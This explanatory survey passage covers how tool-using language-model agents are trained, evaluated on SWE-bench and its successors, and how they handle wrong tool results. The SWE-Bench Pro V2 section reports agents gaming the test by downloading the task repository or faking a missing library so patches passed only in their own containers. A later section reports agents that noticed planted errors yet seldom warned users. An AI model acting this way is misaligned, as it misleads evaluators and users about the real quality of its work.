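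The thermostat agent's invented "living room" could cause the same error. When people who know which room the user means write the transcripts, a tool call that names the living room is good evidence that the user wanted that room. A model trained to imitate those people may later treat its own guess as the user's request.

To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, then asking an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would have done at that point, and training the model to predict the expert's answer. The model's own action stays in the context for the next step, so the model learns how much evidence such an action provides. Recorded transcripts can't be used this way, because if the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

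This matters more for real agents when the transcripts leave out more of what the expert knew. If the context already contains that information, or if observations soon reveal it, the two formulas give nearly the same result, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. A coding agent that guesses the wrong file name, for example, gets an error message on the next turn. The danger is greater for an agent whose tools return "done" even when it has guessed wrong, as the thermostat agent's heater does.

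### Search-R1 and reinforcement learning over whole runs

Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for deep research, should weaken self-delusion, because the model takes its own actions during training and gets no reward for a confident wrong guess. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models to use a search tool on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

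Each training run begins with a question and a short instruction to reason, search if necessary and then answer. When the model finishes a search query, the harness stops it, adds the three best-matching passages to the context and lets it continue. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a note that the action was incorrect. The run ends when the model answers or reaches the maximum number of actions.

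The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Nothing rewards the model for searching, for good queries or for following the format. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the whole run, $\mathcal{R}$ the search engine and $r(x,y)$ the reward, training looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})\big)$$

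The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its size.

The reward has to turn into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. For each token $y_t$, the training algorithm, called PPO, estimates an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the run went better than expected from that point and negative if it went worse. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. Each update increases

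$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function removes the benefit of moving a token's probability beyond about $1 \pm \epsilon$ times its previous value in one update.

The factor $I(y_t)$ is the loss mask, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine. The model still reads the retrieved passages, but training does not adjust it to produce them. Suppose a query has 15 tokens and the passages it returns have 400. Without the mask, most of the update would come from text that Wikipedia's editors wrote, and a correct answer would make the model more likely to write such passages itself. An agent shouldn't learn to do that, because it would then invent its own search results. *R-Search*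 (2025) gives a similar reason for its mask, though it does train on the evidence its model writes in its own words after reading. *MaskSearch* (2025) also uses a mask when fine-tuning on transcripts. Toolformer was fine-tuned without one, using the ordinary objective on texts that included the tool results.

Jin and colleagues tested the mask by removing it. These are average scores of the 7-billion-parameter model over seven sets of questions, five of which played no part in training:

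| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 18.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One search with the question, then an answer | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 without the mask | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

The mask adds almost nine points. Having the tool during training and testing gives the full method a 15.5-point gain over reinforcement learning without search. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less over a single search, from 27.0% to 33.6% at best.

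In the first hundred training steps, the model mainly learned to leave out filler. After that it searched more and more often, although it wasn't rewarded directly for searching, because runs with searches ended in correct answers more often. The reward also has no penalty for extra searches, so it gives a model no reason to skip a search it doesn't need. The training questions may have kept the model from learning to search many times, since most of them need only one or two passages. That might be why Chen and colleagues found that a larger Search-R1 model made fewer than two searches on BrowseComp-Plus questions that needed many more.

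### Training on longer tasks

A single reward at the end of a run works less well as runs get longer. If an agent makes thirty calls and fails because of the fourth, the reward doesn't show which call was wrong. *ToolOPD* (2026) gives the model feedback on individual tokens instead. On WebShop, the simulated store, a model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded in 58.6% of tasks with this method, compared with 10.9% after reinforcement learning from final outcomes.

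Developers now commonly fine-tune on transcripts, then use reinforcement learning. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs from before and after reinforcement learning. The share of calls that went to a general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the model switched to tools made for the task. The model also checked its work more often by reading back what it had written, and it recovered better from failed commands, although error recovery remained its weakest skill.

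Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger example of the same two stages. Beam, released in November 2026 as a model that anyone can download, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Its context window is a million tokens, enough for very long runs. After supervised fine-tuning, Reflection AI trained it by reinforcement learning on software engineering, terminal use, web search, office work and general tool use, whereas Search-R1 trained with one tool on two sets of questions. Beam's reinforcement learning stage produced over 100 million runs in four weeks on about 10,500 processors. Scores were still rising when this stage ended.

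### Needless and missing calls

All this training has made models much better at calling tools, but they still often call at the wrong times. To measure this, one has to decide when a call is necessary, and the answer differs between models. A strong model can multiply two numbers that a weak one cannot. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, the set of misconceptions on which WebGPT was also tested:

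| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missing calls | TruthfulQA: needless calls | TruthfulQA: missing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. The strict definition somewhat overstates the number of missing calls, because a calculator arguably adds little when a model is already right nine times out of ten. But the definition can't explain why Qwen3-8B calls tools too often in arithmetic and too rarely on factual questions. No single adjustment, such as making the model less likely to call tools, would fix both errors.

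The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These could often predict whether a tool was necessary, especially in arithmetic. In most of the wrong decisions, the activations apparently contained the relevant information, but the output didn't reflect it.

A needless call wastes time and money, but it can also spoil an answer. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with and without a web search. When gpt-oss-120b already did well without searching, a search made 32% of its answers worse. When it did less well, a search improved 44%. The researchers then compared each model's own choices with two fixed rules and with the best choice in hindsight. Scores run from 0 to 1, with the share of questions searched in parentheses:

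| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

One of these models always searched and another never did, so neither really chose. GPT-5.5 searched selectively but scored no better than it would have without searching. The last column uses the better of two finished answers, so it benefits from luck and is an upper limit that no agent could fully reach. Choosing when to search is hard partly because a model has to predict what a tool will return. Wu and colleagues could read a model's need for help from its activations fairly well, but they could not reliably predict whether a search would help.

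One explanation for needless calls is the training data. *When2Call* (2025) points out that public datasets contain many examples of models calling available tools and far fewer of models choosing not to. In tests reported in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time even when every available tool was irrelevant, and open models did so up to 37.5% of the time. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a separate paper that shares its main title with Wu and colleagues' work, finds that models have an internal bias toward calling tools, whatever the request. Correcting for this bias reduced needless calls while preserving valid ones.

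Instructions are a cruder remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them. Asking the models to reason first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. Its output said it would call a tool but never included a valid call, so the harness had nothing to run.

A tool can also do harm when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. Adding a related but unnecessary tool, such as one for looking up astronomical data, lowered this to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time, so it would have scored well on a test that checked only whether models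 avoided calling the irrelevant tool. In one question, it correctly named the anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-20b were almost unaffected, so the problem is avoidable. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

### Fluent models that fail in the loop

If tool use followed from general skill with language, a model that writes well should also make a reasonable agent. Diffusion language models provide a test. They fill in many tokens in parallel and refine them over several steps, instead of writing from left to right, and this can make them much faster. Some match ordinary models of their size on general language tests. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, compared four of them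 with two ordinary models on simulated physical tasks, including ALFWorld, and on tool calling:

| Model | Type | Simulated physical tasks | Single-turn tool calls | Multi-turn tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Left to right | 45.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Ministral-8B | Left to right | 31.8% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 7.5% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 3.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
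| Fast-dLLM v2 (7B) | Diffusion | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0% |
| dLLM-Var (8B) | Diffusion | 2.0% | 35.0% | 0% |

The single-turn column covers one of the test's two single-turn sets, and the models rank in the same order on the other. None of the diffusion models completed a multi-turn example.

In the physical tasks, the diffusion models often repeated an action three or more times in a row rather than trying another. In tool calling, most of them tended to produce malformed JSON. Even with three kinds of automatic repair, only 21% of the outputs became valid JSON, and only 14% were correct calls. Fast-dLLM v2 got a misleading 99% on questions where no tool was relevant, mainly because the test counted its frequent broken calls as decisions not to call.

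Lu and colleagues blame parallel generation, which weakens the dependence of each token on earlier ones. This would explain the malformed JSON, since a closing brace is right only if the text before it is complete. But the models also differ in training, and Qwen3-8B may have been trained more on tool use. Giving both kinds of model the same tool training would separate the two explanations. A better decoding technique raised Fast-dLLM v2's success rate in ALFWorld from 3.3% to 10.4%. The diffusion models did better in supporting roles, such as summarizing an agent's memory or selecting tools for another model to call.

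## Coding agents, and one model with and without the loop

A cleaner test of the agent loop keeps the same model and changes only the software around it, because comparisons between models, such as the one with diffusion models, can't show how much the loop itself contributes. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on software repair in *SWE-agent*, using GPT-4 Turbo, one of the leading models at the time.

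The tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 issues (bug reports and other requests from users) in 12 Python projects. For each issue, the model receives the text and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Software applies the patch and runs tests that the model never saw. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch fixes the issue, while the rest already pass and check whether it breaks anything else. The patch succeeds only if all the tests pass.

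### GPT-4 Turbo in three setups

Yang and colleagues' main comparison used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes, to test three setups. In the first, which has no loop, BM25, a word-matching retriever, picks the files that best match the issue, and GPT-4 Turbo reads them and writes a patch in one reply. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo works in a loop with a Linux shell, where it can explore the project, change files and run code. The third, SWE-agent, adds commands designed for language models, and the model writes a thought before each action, as in ReAct.

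| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Issues resolved | Average cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one reply | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Shell, no demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Shell, with a demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, with a demonstration | 18.00% | $1.67 |

A demonstration is a complete worked example included in the model's context. SWE-agent resolved 16.3% of tasks without one, so its special commands add seven percentage points when a demonstration is included and nine when it isn't.

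Every row uses the same GPT-4 Turbo weights, so the model's knowledge of Python didn't change between setups. But the loop changes several things at once. The model can choose its own files, whereas the single reply depends on BM25 to find the right ones. It can run code to see whether a change works. It also reads and writes far more text, at about thirteen times the cost. The same money could have paid for a dozen separate patches, but the model would have had to run them to pick the right one, which it couldn't do without tools.

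Claude 3 Opus scored 4.33% with one reply and 13.00% with SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues give no result for Claude with the plain shell, so the evidence for the special commands comes only from GPT-4 Turbo, the model for which they developed the commands.

### What the special commands do

A plain shell caused GPT-4 Turbo several problems. Printing a long file or running a broad search can fill the context with irrelevant lines. Changing several lines at once takes awkward syntax, and the shell prints nothing to show whether the change was right. SWE-agent offers a few simpler commands instead:

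- Three search commands look for file names or text and list the matches briefly. If there are more than 50, the model gets a request to narrow the search instead of the list.
- A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines, such as 404 to 407, and immediately shows the new version.
- Before an edit takes effect, a program checks it for syntax errors and undefined names. If it finds any, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original.

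When a command prints nothing, the harness returns a message saying that the command ran successfully. This avoids the problem in the thermostat tutorial, where an empty result led the model to say it had no tools. The harness also shortens all but the last five observations to a single line each.

The syntax check can block a change that a model makes in steps. If the model deletes a parameter from a function's header before removing it from the body, the check rejects the first edit because the body still uses the name. The model has to edit the body first or change both at once.

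To find out which of these features helped, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of observations | 15.0% |

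A search tool that showed one match at a time, as many text editors do for people, was worse than no search tool. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

With 300 tasks, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about three points. The edit command therefore clearly helped, but the results for the syntax check and the history could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of handling the history on 37 development tasks, using two models with four combinations of other settings. Shortening old observations scored higher than keeping the full history in seven of the eight cases.

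### Fixing one bug

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, can warn about comments that start with tags such as TODO. Users choose the tags with an option called `--notes`. One SWE-bench issue reports that if the tags are "YES" and "???", Pylint warns about the first and ignores the second.

SWE-agent first reproduced the bug. It created a file with one comment of each kind, ran Pylint on it and got one warning instead of two.

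The model then had to find the code responsible. It searched for `--notes`, but the search program took the two dashes as the start of an option and returned an error. The model then wrote that quotation marks would help, but it sent exactly the same command and got the same error. On the third attempt it searched for "notes" and got 24 matches, nine of them in one file. It opened that file, scrolled down once and found the pattern that recognizes tags.

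The pattern ended in `\b`, which matches only at the edge of a word. It matches between the last letter of "YES" and the colon after it, but not between a question mark and a colon. The model replaced `\b` with `(?=\W|$)`, which accepts a tag if the next character is not a letter, digit or underscore, or if the text ends there. It ran Pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the patch.

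Here the first edit worked. If the second test had still shown one warning, the model could have used that output to revise the patch. From the fifth turn on, the most common actions in successful runs were editing a file and running Python.

The patch passed the hidden tests, but it differs from the Pylint developers' fix, which accepts a tag only before a colon, a space or the end of the text. Unlike that fix, the agent's patch also triggers the warning for `???` when a comment starts with `????`, a case the tests evidently don't cover.

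The loop doesn't help if the model can't make progress with what it sees. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent reproduced the bug but then searched for a file called `derivative.py`, which didn't exist. A search for "Derivative" matched over 182 files. The agent eventually found the right class and scrolled through hundreds of lines of it until its $4 budget ran out, without submitting anything. Across SWE-bench, successful runs took a median of 12 turns, while failed ones took 21 on average. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the failures on SWE-bench Lite. About half were patches that didn't fix the issue or were too specific, and another 23% were series of failed edits.

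### The same loop with different models

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reverses the experiment by keeping the loop fixed and changing the model. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is bash, a standard Linux shell. By September 2026, scores ranged from 7.80% to 97.00%:

| Model | Issues resolved | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
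| Command A | 7.8% | 81,000 | $0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 1.11 million | $0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 685,000 | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 1.36 million | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 978,000 | $1.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 96.4% | 764,000 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 1.09 million | $1.29 |

The loop alone is far from enough. Command A had the same tool as Opus 5 but resolved only 14% of the tasks that take less than 15 minutes and none of those that take over an hour. Part of the difference probably comes from training on long runs with tools, which developers now do on a large scale.

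GPT-4 Turbo's 18% doesn't belong in this table because Lite and Verified are different task sets. Verified contains 500 tasks that human reviewers selected for clear descriptions and correct tests. Even scores on Verified can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calls, and according to SWE-bench their results are not necessarily comparable.

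Vals AI also tried specialized harnesses, but they did no better than bash alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But Claude Code and Codex cost less than half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent with the same model.

### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models because the top scores are so close to 100%. OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own scores for other reasons, explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name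 fails.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original fixes when another model prompted them for details. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

Together, these findings make the highest scores look suspicious. OpenAI considered about 82 flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass even with a correct solution. Yet Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it passed at least about 67 of the flawed ones. A good programmer can sometimes guess what a project would name a function, but an obvious alternative explanation is that the model remembered the fixes.

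It is less certain how much memory raises scores overall. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched Verified tasks with similar fixes outside SWE-bench from the same projects. When asked to name a file that the fix had changed, GPT-4.1 without tools succeeded on 71% of the Verified tasks and 61% of the others, but with 100 pairs the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 points. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing tasks classified as contaminated lowers the scores of the top ten entries on Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value. The reduction exceeds 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, although Verified has only 42 of these.

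A model may find the answer in the task itself instead of remembering it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that about a third of successful patches involved a solution already in the issue or its comments.

Memorized fixes are a poor explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 2.67% to 18%, because the same weights produced both scores. The loop could have helped the model recall a fix by showing it the surrounding code, but then it would probably have done better on older issues, whose fixes had had more time to get into training data. It resolved 17% of the Lite issues from before 2020 and 23% of those from 2023.

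### Harder successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and many of its fixes span multiple files. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

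*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October, repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and dropped 89. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. On the 51 hardest, scores ranged from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5. Dan and colleagues chose those 51 partly because several models had failed them, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how well they do typical work.

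The new version also prevents some forms of cheating. With internet access, Opus 5 downloaded the task's repository in 25 of 642 runs. Without internet access, some agents that couldn't download a missing software library made a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the agents' own containers but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to a clean copy. The researchers now block internet access and grade every patch in a clean copy, but they can't remove what a model learned about these public projects in training.

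DeepSWE avoids that problem with new tasks that people wrote for real projects. It also uses mini-SWE-agent. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 75% on Verified. DeepSWE's tasks also require much longer solutions, so the drop reflects their greater difficulty as well as any help the model got on Verified from remembering answers. In July 2026, Opus 5 led Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI (2026) runs, with 62.1% of tasks passing the behavioral tests.

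### Do special commands still help?

Dan and colleagues also ran three openly available models in three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent offers only bash, while Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools hardly changed the scores of the two stronger models. GPT-4 Turbo had gained seven points from its special commands, but newer models apparently handle a plain shell well enough. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, still varied by 7.5 points across harnesses. It was higher than with bash alone in one harness with extra tools and lower in the other.

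The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. After accounting for harness, programming language and length of run, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This is a correlation, and an agent that is stuck may never get as far as testing.

### Code as an action

A bash command is itself a short program, so a model with only bash can do more in one turn than the phrase "one tool" suggests. A JSON call runs a single function, but if an action is code, the model can combine several calls with loops, conditions and variables. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, describe this approach, known as CodeAct, as a generalization of ReAct. With the thermostat's two tools, for example, a model could write:

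```python
for room in ["kitchen", "bedroom", "living room"]:
    if read_temperature(room) < 18:
        turn_on_heat(room)
```

With JSON calls, the model would request three readings on one turn and call the heater tool for each cold room on the next. The program does all of this in one turn, and the readings enter the context only if the code prints them. The difference grows with the number of calls. An agent that needs one setting from 200 files can search them all in one program and print a single line.

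The disadvantage is that the model has to write the code that handles the readings before it receives them. If a sensor returns −40, the program turns on the heat, while a model that read the number first might have flagged it as suspect. Code is also harder to control. A harness can check a JSON call against a schema and require the user's approval before running a write tool, but it can't easily determine what an arbitrary program will do. SWE-agent therefore runs its commands in a container, isolated from the rest of the computer.

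Current models use this freedom in fairly simple ways. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, let GPT-5.4 write programs that controlled both its tools and its own context. The model often chained calls, batched them or made one depend on another's success, but it rarely started additional agents and never did so successfully on the coding tasks.

### The cost of rereading

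Whatever the action format, every turn adds text that the model has to read again on all later turns. If the context starts with $S$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens per turn, the model reads this many over $n$ turns:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(S + g(k-1)\big) = nS + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and issue text, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens. Over 50 turns, it reads

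$$50 \times 5{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 1{,}225 = 2{,}700{,}000$$

tokens, although the last request contains only 103,000. Over 100 turns, it reads 10.4 million, almost four times as many. This is how a short bug fix can take a million tokens in Vals AI's results. In this example, the agent passes that number on its thirtieth turn.

Caching removes most of this repeated computation. If it works perfectly, the model processes each of the 103,000 tokens once, and the 2.6 million repeats come from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one (prices vary), the run costs about as much as 363,000 new tokens instead of 2.7 million.

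SWE-agent shortens old observations, which interferes with caching because a token can come from the cache only if everything before it is unchanged. Suppose reducing an observation to one line removes 1,700 of its turn's 2,000 tokens. The agent then reads only about 1.0 million tokens over 50 turns. But on each turn from the seventh on, the harness changes an earlier passage, and the model has to reprocess the 10,000 tokens after it. At the same cache price, the run costs as much as 511,000 new tokens, which is more than keeping the full history would cost. Shortening may still improve the agent's answers, since models can lose track of details in a long context.

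O'Connor's results fit this calculation. GPT-5.4 often dropped tool results after reading them once, and it used about a quarter as many tokens as in Codex, though the difference in cost was smaller.

### Compaction

Compaction shortens the context in one large step instead of a little on every turn. When the context approaches its limit, the model writes a summary of the work so far, and the harness starts a new context with the original instructions and the summary. If the agent above compacts its context once, after 25 turns, with a 3,000-token summary, it reads about 1.6 million tokens in total instead of 2.7 million. It loses the cache only once and can continue past the limit of its context window.

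The summary has to leave out some details, and the model writes it before it's clear which ones will be needed. A coding agent might record that it fixed a test but omit the error message, then run into the same error forty turns later. WebGPT's summaries had this problem at every step.

A harness can reduce the loss by keeping the full history outside the context, where the model can search it. Li and colleagues tested this on StuLife, a simulation of a student's year with 1,284 sequential tasks. In their system, called JAZ, an agent whose context is nearly full hands the remaining work to a new agent, along with a summary and a variable that contains the entire history. The new agent can use code to search that variable without reading all of it. With JAZ, GPT-5.4 nano passed 73% of the 207 tasks that depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. It passed 39% when the researchers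 removed the variables that held the history and the original prompt.

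## Agents given wrong, empty or very long tool results

The thermostat agent's fake reading of 25 looked like any other reading, but many wrong results show more signs of error. They may contradict something the model already knows or contain nothing that could answer the question. Three groups of researchers recently tested how agents handle such results, as well as correct results that are too long to process easily.

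### Planted errors

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a program that runs Python code, and a sub-agent, which is another language model that does part of the work and reports back. The agents made their own tool calls, and the researchers altered the results before the agents received them.

For search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and had another model edit the search results so that a chosen wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the wrong answer could be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, but in other runs it was "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name, or "11". The sub-agent summarized papers and novels, and one central claim in each summary was replaced by a false one. For example, in the summary of the paper that introduced the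 transformer, the design used convolution instead of attention. For code, the researchers took 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

Let $E$ mean that the planted error reached the agent, $A$ that the agent's final answer contains it, and $K$ that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The two main measures are

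$$\text{adoption rate} = P(A \mid E) \qquad \text{override rate} = P(A \mid E, K)$$

These are the averages over the 14 models for plausible errors:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents repeated absurd errors less often. They gave an unrelated answer such as "11" in 12.6% of search runs, compared with 36.9% for an invented name or number.

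Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided. When given altered tool output, GPT-5.4 nano gave up 60.2% of its correct answers and Muse-Glimmer only 4.7%, so skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the difference.

### When believing a tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, since people give models tools precisely to correct and extend what they know. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy with unaltered results. On the search questions, these six averaged about 53% without a tool and 94.2% with correct results. Suppose such a model believed every result and was therefore wrong whenever the result was. If a share $w$ of results were wrong, search would still be worth using as long as

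$$0.942\,(1-w) > 0.527$$

which holds until about 44% of the results are wrong. For arithmetic, where the six models were right 86% of the time unaided and 99.8% with working code, the limit is about 14%.

The override rate is the better test because it counts only questions on which the model had a correct answer to lose. Even so, a model doesn't know in advance which of its answers are correct. Say its memory is right with probability $m$ and the tool, independently, with probability $s$. When the two disagree, the odds that the tool is the one that's right are

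$$\frac{s\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-s)}$$

If a search tool is right 95% of the time and the agent's memory is right 55% of the time, the tool is about 16 times as likely to be right when the two disagree. If the memory is right 99% of the time, it is about 5 times as likely to be right as the tool. A sensible agent would therefore often give up an answer it is unsure of, even a correct one, but seldom a fact it knows well.

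The models made this distinction only weakly. They adopted errors more often for facts that change quickly (77%) than for facts that never change (60%), which is reasonable. But on questions they could answer correctly, the altered results overrode their answers about equally often for both kinds of fact (56% and 54%). All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

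The same reasoning makes the study's most alarming result, an override rate of 91.9%, less worrying. In that test, a sub-agent read a long text and reported on it to the agent, which then had to answer a multiple-choice question but had not seen the text itself. Without the report, the models chose the right option 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so many of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

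Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the plausible error in 49% to 59% of runs, with override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each override rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to rank the four models, but they make it unlikely that the problem is confined to small models.

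### Search that makes answers worse

A search engine can displace a model's correct answer even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, giving Qwen3-8B direct access to tools raised its score on two sets of questions that require looking things up. But its score fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. With only 198 questions, a five-point drop could be chance, but the score also fell with thinking mode on, and it fell in both modes for a 32-billion-parameter model, by between 1.0 and 6.5 points.

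In one run, the model knew the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a different value, and the agent used that in a calculation, which ran without error and gave a wrong answer. In another, every search came back empty, and the model returned no answer to a question it could have answered from what it learned in training. An empty result only means that one query failed. When the same model was asked about a castle in the city where a band was formed, it guessed the Tower of London without tools. With tools, three searches found nothing, but a reworded query identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and the next search found the castle, Casa Loma.

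### Noticing an error without mentioning it

Agents often seem to detect that a result is wrong and use it anyway. Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning of two Qwen models in the runs where they adopted a wrong number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem in 88% of one model's runs and 96% of the other's, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. The ReAct agent also acted against its own thought when it named the wrong pack of chips and then bought the right one.

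Users rarely learned of these doubts. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error included a warning about it. Muse-Glimmer wrote most of the warnings, and excluding its answers, the figure is 1.5%.

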